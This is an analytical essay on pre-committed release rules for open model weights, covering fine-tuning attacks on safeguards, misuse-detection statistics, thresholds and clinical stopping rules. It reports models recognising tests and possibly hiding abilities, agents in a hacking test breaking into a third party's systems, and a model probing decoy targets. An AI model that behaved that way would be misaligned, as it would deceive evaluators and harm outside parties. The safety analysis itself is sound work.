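The reassuring findings on cybersecurity have quickly become outdated. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it placed Astra at Critical, the level above. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one demanding set of simulated attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has since done the same.

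AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of the previous year. A developer repeating the gpt-oss study today would therefore start with a model that already has many of the general skills whose absence limited gpt-oss. Fine-tuning might add more to such a model than it did in 2025, so the small gain OpenAI measured is not a reason to skip the test.

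A finding that a model is "no better than existing open models" is less reassuring than it used to be, because existing open models can now do more. Small increases from one release to the next can also add up, so Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Whether the safeguards survive

A developer can also test how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's refusals, and the results are usually discouraging. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six published defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open-weight models and trained the models on harmful examples for longer than such evaluations normally do. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful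 only by becoming less capable, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

The attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has chosen a defence and released the weights. A statement that safeguards "withstood fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it includes how much fine-tuning was done. A usable specification would require testers to measure harmfulness and general ability at several points during training, and would include a rule for what happens if harmfulness is still rising when their budget runs out.

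This observation is mainly useful when the safeguards hold. Current safeguards nearly always fail eventually, on harmless and dangerous models alike, so a failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence about which kind of model the developer has. After a failure, the important thing is what the model can do without refusals, which a worst-case fine-tuning test measures directly.

Removing dangerous material from training data may protect a model for longer than teaching the finished model to refuse. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, although it cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later. Its effect also needs testing case by case. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar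 model trained without the same reduction.

### What "no misuse observed" proves

Developers often cite an absence of reported misuse, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it found "no strong evidence" that GPT-2 had been misused. How much this proves depends on the number of cases and on how many instances of misuse the developer would have noticed.

Suppose misuse occurs in a fraction p of cases, where a case might be one customer's use of a hosted model over 60 days. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misuse in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case of misuse more than 95% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np is about 3 at the bound, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

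The bound of 3/n on p assumes that monitoring detects every event. If it detects only a fraction d of them, detected events occur at a rate of p × d, and the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d).

| Share of misuse that monitoring notices | Upper bound on the misuse rate after 1,000 cases with none observed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.3% |
| One event in 2 | 0.6% |
| One event in 10 | 3% |
| One event in 50 | 15% |
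| Three events in 1,000 | About 100% |

In the last row, the developer's clean record rules out practically nothing.

The strength of an absence of misuse reports as evidence of safety depends on how much misuse monitoring detects. Suppose a safe model would lead to no misuse and a dangerous one to misuse in 1% of cases. With perfect detection, 1,000 cases of the dangerous model would almost certainly produce a report, so an absence of reports would be excellent evidence of safety. If monitoring detects one event in 50, the dangerous model would still produce no reports 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 83%.

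The developer of a hosted model can estimate d by paying a team to misuse the model in agreed ways, without telling the people who monitor it, and counting how many attempts the monitors catch. The estimate is rough because it covers only the kinds of misuse the team thought of, but it is much better than having no estimate.

Once the weights are public, d becomes small, because the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Users can remove any watermark, and an investigator who finds a malicious program may be unable to tell which model helped to write it. Serious misuse may also take longer to prepare than the observation window lasts. The value of d is also often unknown, because calculating it would require counting the events that nobody noticed. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as altered versions on public sites, but they acknowledge that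 these do not fully make up for what the developer can no longer see.

The assumption that cases are independent is also doubtful. One criminal group might hold 200 accounts, and one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to thousands of people who could not have removed them themselves. Early partners are also unusual. If a developer gives 1,000 vetted security researchers access and none of them commits a crime, that doesn't show how other users would behave. The formula also assumes that the developer looks at the data only once, at a time fixed in advance. Repeated looks require a correction.

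Misuse reports are still useful. If monitoring detects one event in 50, a single confirmed case suggests that there may have been about 50. A rule can sensibly halt a release when misuse is found, yet treat a lack of reports as very weak evidence for proceeding.

The same arithmetic applies to test scores. Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of its 41 ExploitBench tasks, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 7%. This bound covers only tasks like those 41, which all involved known flaws in a single program and were attempted with the testers' tools and settings.

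### Incidents with comparable models

Another developer's experience can partly make up for poor visibility into how published weights are used. NTIA recommended using closed models as a leading indicator of what open models will later do. If a closed model reached similar ability six months earlier, its developer has had six months of logs to search for abuse, and would have noticed a larger share of it than anyone could with published weights.

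A rule would need to define which models are comparable, for example those scoring within five points of each other on a named test, and which reports count as incidents. It should also treat good and bad news differently. A quiet record with a hosted model may be due to filters and closed accounts, which will not protect a published one. A serious incident is harder to dismiss. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, but a developer publishing the weights of a similarly capable model could not rely on those safeguards.

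If a model is more capable than any already in use, the developer can learn little about it from incidents with existing models and has to rely on tests.

### Whether defenders are ready

A model does less harm if people have prepared for it. AISI treats the months between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and a release rule could check whether they have. For a model that finds software flaws, the obvious measure is again the share of serious flaws that maintainers have fixed.

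Suppose partners report 400 serious flaws in the first week and maintainers repair 300 of them, or 75%, by day 60. If the partners report 200 more on day 59, the share repaired drops to 50%, although nobody has become less safe. A developer impatient to publish would then have a reason to discourage its partners from looking. Setting the list of flaws at the start avoids this, provided the rule deals separately with anything alarming that turns up later. The rule should also define what counts as a repair, because a maintainer may issue an update months before most users install it, and an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime. A count of disclosed flaws, like the one on Z.ai's register, would not show how many have been repaired.

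Even a perfect repair rate covers only flaws that somebody has already found, and people who download the weights can point the model at software that no partner examined. The repair rate also doesn't measure readiness in biology, where the equivalent might be the share of DNA suppliers that check their orders for dangerous sequences. Readiness is best used as a condition alongside a capability test, since good preparation can make a given capability score more tolerable but can't replace measuring it.

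### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and one that holds back in a test would look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and also exploit loopholes in evaluations.

In the earlier invented test, 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and always behave well enough to pass it, the pass rate for dangerous models rises to 65% and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4. Someone who began 80% confident that the model was safe would then be 85% confident after a pass, instead of 92%.

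This is a particular problem for tests of what a model will do when left alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. That may be entirely because OpenAI has trained Astra to respect security restrictions, but a model that had learned to spot decoys would get the same result.

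Worst-case fine-tuning is probably less vulnerable to a model hiding its abilities, because the testers reward the model for succeeding and so train it out of holding back. But the training may not reach every ability that the model could conceal. A rule can require testers to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, and to repeat some tasks in a setting that resembles ordinary work. If the scores differ, the one that shows greater dangerous ability should count.

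### When capability arrives later

A model's published weights don't change, but people may later get more out of the model by building better tools for it, letting it work for longer, or training it further with a method that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. OpenAI's model card describes its own cyber results as likely lower bounds for this reason, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

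The size of the effect varies a great deal. It was large for GLM-5.3, which gained its advantage over GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model and scored far higher once Japanese testers corrected their software settings. Most of the extra methods that OpenAI tried with gpt-oss achieved little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code in private, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate depends on the price of an attempt, which tends to fall.

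A developer can get some idea of whether more effort would raise a score by plotting the score against the effort spent, as AISI does when it charts progress through a simulated attack against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the final score mostly reflects the budget. A flat curve suggests that more of the same effort would add little, but a new technique could still raise the score.

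Comparisons between models may stay valid longer than absolute scores, since better tools often help every model. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This gives a developer some reason to trust a finding that its model adds little to what is already available. A finding that the model cannot do something dangerous needs a date, because it reflects what testers could achieve with the tools they had at the time, and the weights will still be in circulation after the tools improve.

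## Setting the thresholds

After choosing what to observe, a developer has to set the value at which the decision changes from proceed to halt. AI companies have mostly approached this through if-then commitments, which say that if a model has capability X, the company will delay deployment until protection Y is in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a Carnegie Endowment primer in September 2024.

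In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The required safeguards, Y, are to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and to store its weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model.

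People can support a commitment to pre-specified criteria without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive, because the protections apply only once such models arrive. If they never do, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

### Tripwires and the tests that warn of them

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. In December 2024, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six:

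- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
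- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after society had responded. This excludes some serious crimes. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents.

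Developers use substitute tests for the first tripwire because the ideal experiment would be too dangerous to run. It would have amateurs try to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without.

| Test | Cost | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers written questions about biology | Low | A poor score is reassuring; a good score settles little |
| The model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon | High | Success means that the developer should assume the model may have crossed the tripwire |

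Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the most demanding test that anyone could run within a year or so. An easier question-and-answer test works as a warning because a model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't coach an amateur through the lab work. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to help someone whose cell culture has died. A rule that halts release on a good score in the easier test will therefore stop many safe models. It makes more sense to hold the release at that point and run the limit eval.

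As models improve, cheap tests can no longer rule out danger. In 2025, the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss already gave better long written answers about biological threats than human experts did, so a test of such answers can't clear a similar model today. A developer whose rule contains only cheap tests then can't tell a knowledgeable model from a dangerous one.

### What is left of the "then"

Publishing weights rules out most of the protections that could serve as Y.

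| Protection | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Filtering requests and answers | Users can switch it off |
| Monitoring use and closing accounts | The developer can no longer do either |
| Keeping the weights secure | Publication ends it |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Partly works, but users can supply the material themselves |
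| Repairing software and screening DNA orders | Still works |

For a hosted model, "then" usually means adding safeguards and delaying release until they are ready. For published weights, it usually means withholding the weights. The last two rows show the exceptions, where a developer could retrain the model on filtered data and test it again, or wait until defenders have made a measurable amount of progress. A commitment that requires only "appropriate safeguards" gives much less protection when the weights are public, even though the wording is the same for both kinds of release.

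### A threshold from gains and losses

Karnofsky considers a protection worthwhile if the expected damage it prevents outweighs its downsides, including delays to useful applications. The same comparison gives a threshold for release.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights gains society B if the model is safe and loses it H if the model is dangerous, while withholding them gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH. This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + H), so the developer should proceed only if

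p < B / (B + H)

If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the value of a safe release, assuming a dangerous release would cost $100 billion on average.

| Gain if the model is safe | Loss if it is dangerous | Proceed only if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 9% |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
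| $100 million | $100 billion | 0.1% |

Doctors have used this reasoning for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, their model assigns a value to each of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who is or is not ill. The release formula has four corresponding outcomes, but assigns zero to the two in which the weights are withheld.

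H is the average loss from releasing a dangerous model, not the worst-case loss. If a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster and otherwise does no harm, H is $10 billion. B includes only the benefit that publication adds. If the public can already use the model through the developer's servers and gets 80% of the benefit that way, B is the remaining 20%, which lowers a 1% threshold to about 0.2%.

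The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. A developer gets much of B as customers and reputation, while other people bear nearly all of H, so a developer that counted only its own gains and losses would set the threshold far too high. In addition, the formula treats each model as either dangerous or safe, although danger varies by degree.

### The value of waiting

The largest omission is that a developer can wait and learn more. Suppose H is 99B and the model is exactly 1% likely to be dangerous, so that publishing now has an expected value of zero. The developer could instead run another test, which 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass, and publish only after a pass. If the delay costs 5% of B, the expected value of testing first is

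0.99 × 0.9B − 0.01 × 0.3 × 99B − 0.05B ≈ 0.54B

Waiting is therefore worth more than half the total benefit of a safe release. Repeating the comparison for other values of p produces two thresholds.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22% | Proceed without the extra test |
| 0.22% to 2.8% | Hold and run the test |
| Above 2.8% | Halt, because even a pass would not justify release |

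*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how, in Pauker and Kassirer's approach, an imperfect test splits the single treatment threshold in two. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test first.

The width of the hold zone depends on how good the next test is and how much is lost by delay. If the loss from delay were half of B, the zone would shrink to between 0.9% and 1.3%. If no further test is available, there is nothing to wait for and the hold zone disappears. This is a good reason to name the follow-up test in the rule, because a developer without a follow-up test can hold indefinitely or until it loses patience.

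### From a probability to a test score

A laboratory can't measure the probability of danger directly, so the rule has to express it as a score. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies first decide how much risk they will accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. They reasoned that risk is what matters but capability is much easier to measure.

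Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The 1% above is the probability that a model is dangerous, not of a disaster, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. Engineers in those industries also have far more experience of failures to base their estimates on.

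The release plan invented in the first section shows how the conversion could work. A laboratory fine-tuned a copy of the model and counted how many of 40 test break-ins it completed. Suppose safe models complete 10% of such tasks on average, dangerous ones complete 30%, and success on one task doesn't affect another. For k completed break-ins, the likelihood ratio is

(0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ) / (0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁴⁰⁻ᵏ)

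The last column assumes that the model was 20% likely to be dangerous before the test.

| Break-ins completed | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 405 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 105 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 27 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 7 | 3% |
| 7 | 1.8 | 12% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 35% |

A threshold of 1% therefore means publishing at 5 break-ins or fewer, the limit in the invented plan. If the developer also has the follow-up test described above, and that test's errors are unrelated to the first test's, the rule becomes to proceed at 3 break-ins or fewer, hold at 4 or 5, and halt at 6 or more.

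Large changes in the disputed inputs produce fairly small changes in the limit. Someone who initially thinks the model is 50% likely to be dangerous would choose a limit of 4, and someone who starts at 5% would choose 6. Raising H from 9 times B to 999 times B lowers the limit only from 6 to 3. People who disagree strongly about the value of open models could therefore accept similar limits. This result depends on a clear gap between the scores of safe and dangerous models. If many models would complete about 20% of the tasks, the test would be much worse at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

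#### A margin for error

The table accounts for luck, but not for testers who consistently succeed less often with a model than attackers will. Suppose the laboratory gets only two-thirds of the successes that a determined attacker would. A dangerous model would then complete about 20% of the tasks in the test and a safe one about 7%. Recalculating the likelihood ratios gives a limit of 2. Cutting the original limit of 5 by a third would give 3, which is too high because a test with fewer successes also gives less information.

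Karnofsky recommends a buffer for this reason, so that the required response takes effect when a model is near the tripwire, not only when it has clearly crossed it. For published weights, the buffer also has to cover whatever people later learn to do with the model. Its size matters more than most other inputs, but developers have little evidence for choosing it. Japan's AI Safety Institute raised GLM-5.3's score more than thirteenfold by changing three settings. The difference came from a mistake in the test setup that a buffer of any reasonable size would not have covered, so a rule needs checks for broken tests as well as a buffer.

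#### When there are several thresholds

Most rules will include more than one test, and they must specify whether failing one test is enough to halt the release. The table uses two tests that each fail 10% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, and whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Safe models halted | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 10% | 30% |
| Halt if the model fails either test | 19% | 9% |
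| Halt only if it fails both | 1% | 51% |

Halting if a model fails either test is better when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is here. It is also the only sensible rule when the tests cover separate dangers, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. But each added test makes a false alarm more likely. With five such tests, a rule that halted on any failure would stop 41% of safe models. A developer can reduce this by making each test more accurate, or by responding to a single failure with a hold and a specified retest. Requiring several failures before even a hold would save time, but dangerous models would be released more often.

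### Absolute and marginal thresholds

The break-in limit is an absolute threshold because it does not depend on what other models can do. A marginal threshold applies to the difference between the new model and a baseline, such as the best model anyone can already download.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a method for assessing open models. The assessor identifies a specific threat, establishes the level of risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties. They were responding to studies that showed a model could provide dangerous information but did not check whether a web search could do the same. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left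 the analysis incomplete.

The case for marginal thresholds is strong. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, H in the formula is close to zero and the threshold for p is close to 100%. Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare for their absolute probability to be estimated reliably, but that testers can still find that one model is more capable than another.

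The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, so it would be unwise to apply it to a model like GLM-5.3. They also said their method was not a complete framework for release decisions, since it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits and cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of.

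#### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the expected yearly harm from public models by at most 10%, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

| Releases at the limit | Harm compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 2.1 times |
| 25 | 11 times |
| 50 | 117 times |

Every release complies with the rule, so the rule never stops the increase. Five developers that each published five such models a year would reach the third row in twelve months. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the same warning about "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stays fixed, so a marginal threshold measured against it works as an absolute one. For example, a rule that fixed the baseline at the start and allowed harm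 to double would block the eighth release in the table.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. One company could therefore proceed with a release after the same test result that leads another to halt.

Competitors' models are the most troubling choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to them, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI, for example, said it might lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and publicly acknowledging the change, and while staying more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard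 to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They argue that a company often can't know how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. They also doubt that an additional risky model adds no harm, since criminals may not know about the first model, may find it hard to switch to it, or may do more with two models than with one.

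Some of these objections are weaker when both models have public weights. A developer can download the rival's model and test it directly, and it has little need to assess safeguards that anyone can remove. However, the accumulation problem is worse, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases when the total becomes too high.

A sensible rule would use both an absolute and a relative threshold. The developer could publish a model that added little to what was already available, but would halt if the model exceeded an absolute ceiling, however little it added. The ceiling would achieve less if another developer had already published a model above it, but without a ceiling, a series of individually reasonable releases would never have to end.

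### Zones, and whether judgement can be fixed in advance

Tse and colleagues combine absolute and marginal thresholds in their November 2026 framework. The absolute thresholds are red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. Both come from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The marginal thresholds determine how much scrutiny a release needs. Models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well below them get lighter treatment.

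The thresholds determine whether a model falls in the framework's green, yellow or red zone, and so whether the developer releases it fully, restricts or stages the release, or suspends it. A model counts as green only if altered versions would also be acceptably safe. A suspension lasts until the developer has evaluated the model again. If someone discovers only after the weights are public that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework's only remaining response is for others to take defensive measures.

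Tse and colleagues also want thresholds set at a lower capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, but don't say how much lower. The formula can help estimate the difference. Suppose a company's filters and monitoring stop nine out of ten harmful uses of a hosted model. Without them, the same capability would do ten times as much harm. If H was 9.9 times B with the protections, it becomes 99 times B without them, and the acceptable probability of danger falls from about 9% to 1%.

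Under the framework, the thresholds still depend on holistic judgement. A model crosses a threshold when its capabilities, likely misusers and surroundings together create more risk than society can absorb, but Tse and colleagues give no units for measuring any of these factors.

A developer can decide much of this before the results arrive. The invented example in the table below combines the break-in test with one measure of society's readiness.

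| Break-ins completed out of 40 | Less than 80% of serious flaws repaired | At least 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 4 or 5 | Hold | Proceed |
| 6 to 8 | Halt | Hold |
| 9 or more | Halt | Halt |

Filling in the table's cells takes judgement, and the people doing it can debate potential attackers and the state of the world's defences for as long as they like before the test begins. After that, they only have to look up the answer. The table can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw, so the rule should leave some discretion. For published weights, the rule could let decision-makers change a proceed to a hold, but not a hold or halt to a proceed. They would sometimes delay a safe model for a poor reason, but they can correct that mistake.

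The rule should also specify how to treat inconclusive results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork programme, compared models with a set of yellow lines. None crossed the lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but in biology and chemistry the testers could not rule out that most of the leading models were in the yellow zone. A developer that treats inconclusive results as green would publish those models in full. Because publication is permanent, the safer default is to treat them as yellow and keep the release staged.

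Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not report the results of those evaluations or assign the model to a zone. Since Z.ai helped write the framework, a worked classification of its own model would have been a useful demonstration.

### How precisely companies state their thresholds

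Other frameworks are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

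Numerical thresholds were rare. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would trigger action, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. None scored above 10% for measurable safeguard requirements, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Some companies have described a large H in the formula, but none has published a value for p or stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

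| Company | Threshold | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI research produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Little; an outsider with the data could check it |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse | How probable this must be |
| Google DeepMind | A model speeds up AI research substantially compared with "historical rates" | How much faster; the previous version gave a doubling as an example |
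| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | An absolute limit, since the answer depends on what other models can do |

The scores need careful interpretation, partly because Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. They marked the companies against a standard they call aspirational, and gave credit for what a document contains, not for whether its thresholds are well chosen or whether the company follows them. A company with strict private thresholds, as OpenAI says it has for biology, gets no credit for them. That seems fair when the question is whether outsiders can hold a company to its rule, but it makes a low score weak evidence of carelessness inside the company.

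Some of the documents have since changed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with version 3, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Tse and colleagues cite a second version of Meta's framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Z.ai, which the study lists as Zhipu AI, was one of six companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not yet published one.

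Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the highest-scoring competitor on each criterion would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight. It would score only 28% on the part of the assessment that covers thresholds, so a developer that wants a precise release rule will have to write most of it without an example to follow.

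## Stopping rules from clinical trials

A developer in a staged release usually reviews its evidence more than once, because misuse reports arrive every week and testers may rerun an evaluation whenever the safeguards change. Clinical researchers also have to judge evidence as it accumulates. They want to stop a trial as soon as the new treatment clearly helps or harms patients compared with a control group, but early results are often misleading. They therefore fix a stopping rule before the trial begins. The rule specifies the interim looks (the points at which someone examines the results so far) and a stopping boundary, which is the result at each look that would end the trial early.

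### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Most trials test at the 5% level. This means that if the treatment has no effect, there is a 5% chance of a false positive, a difference that is due to luck but large enough to count as real. If researchers test at this level at each of five evenly spaced looks at the data and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%, according to lecture notes from SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a University of Washington summer course.

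| Look | Chance of a first false positive at this look | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 14.2% |

The total grows because each look is another chance for a false positive, and a trial that stops on a lucky result never collects the data that would have corrected it. If each of the five looks used new patients, the total would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. It is lower because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. The total still grows with every added look. The chance of a false positive is 25% after twenty looks, and a researcher who could keep looking forever would be certain to get one eventually.

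In a weight release, the equivalent of a false positive in a clinical trial is a miss, meaning a dangerous model that passes the test. The invented test in the first section misses 30% of dangerous models. Suppose a developer runs up to five versions of the test, moving to a new one after each failure, and publishes the model after its first pass. If the results are independent, a dangerous model has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of being published. Almost every safe model would also pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3 to 1.2.

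### Boundaries for five looks

Researchers can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. They usually express the evidence as a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. With a single look, the 5% level corresponds to a z-score of 1.96 in either direction. The table gives the two best-known boundaries for five looks. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the treatment does nothing.

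| Look | Pocock: z-score | Pocock: p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Stuart Pocock proposed the constant boundary in 1977. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls with each look, with a value of 4.56/√k at look k. *Interim Analysis*, a 1994 review of these methods by DeMets and Lan, gives the same values.

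The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a z-score of 2.2 at the end of the trial would no longer count as positive. Researchers have to enrol more patients to compensate. In SISCER's example, a trial that needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks needs 168 with four O'Brien-Fleming looks and 195 with four Pocock looks. Pocock himself now recommends against using his constant boundary.

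Researchers also have to choose the boundary before they see the data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied several designs to a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two-thirds of the way through, the Pocock-type design would have stopped the trial as unpromising, because the treated patients' rate of progression or death was 0.88 times the other group's. The O'Brien-Fleming-type design would have continued the trial with a rate 0.87 times the other group's. The two designs had different planned sizes, but the evidence was practically the same, so researchers free to choose between them at that point could have decided whether the trial continued.

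### Looks at unplanned times

Both boundaries assume that researchers fix the number of looks in advance and gather equal amounts of data between them. In practice, committees meet when their members are available, so the amounts can differ. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, the monitoring board stopped the trial at the sixth of seven planned looks, with a z-score of 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. Critics then pointed out that the looks had followed the calendar rather than the number of deaths.

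That experience led Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, to a more flexible method called error spending. The researchers treat the false-positive rate as a budget and decide in advance how much of it they may have spent by the time any given fraction of the data is in. For a trial that tests only for benefit, with a budget of 2.5%, a common choice is

spent by fraction t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

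where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SISCER works through a trial that will end after 200 deaths.

| Deaths at the look | Fraction of planned data | Budget spent so far | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 29% | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 55% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.5% | 1.97 |

If the board adds a look at 150 deaths, a computer can calculate its boundary from the same formula. The method assumes that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results. A board could cheat by calling an extra meeting whenever the z-score came close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that the most determined abuse would only double the false-positive rate, and that the effect is much smaller with the usual formulas.

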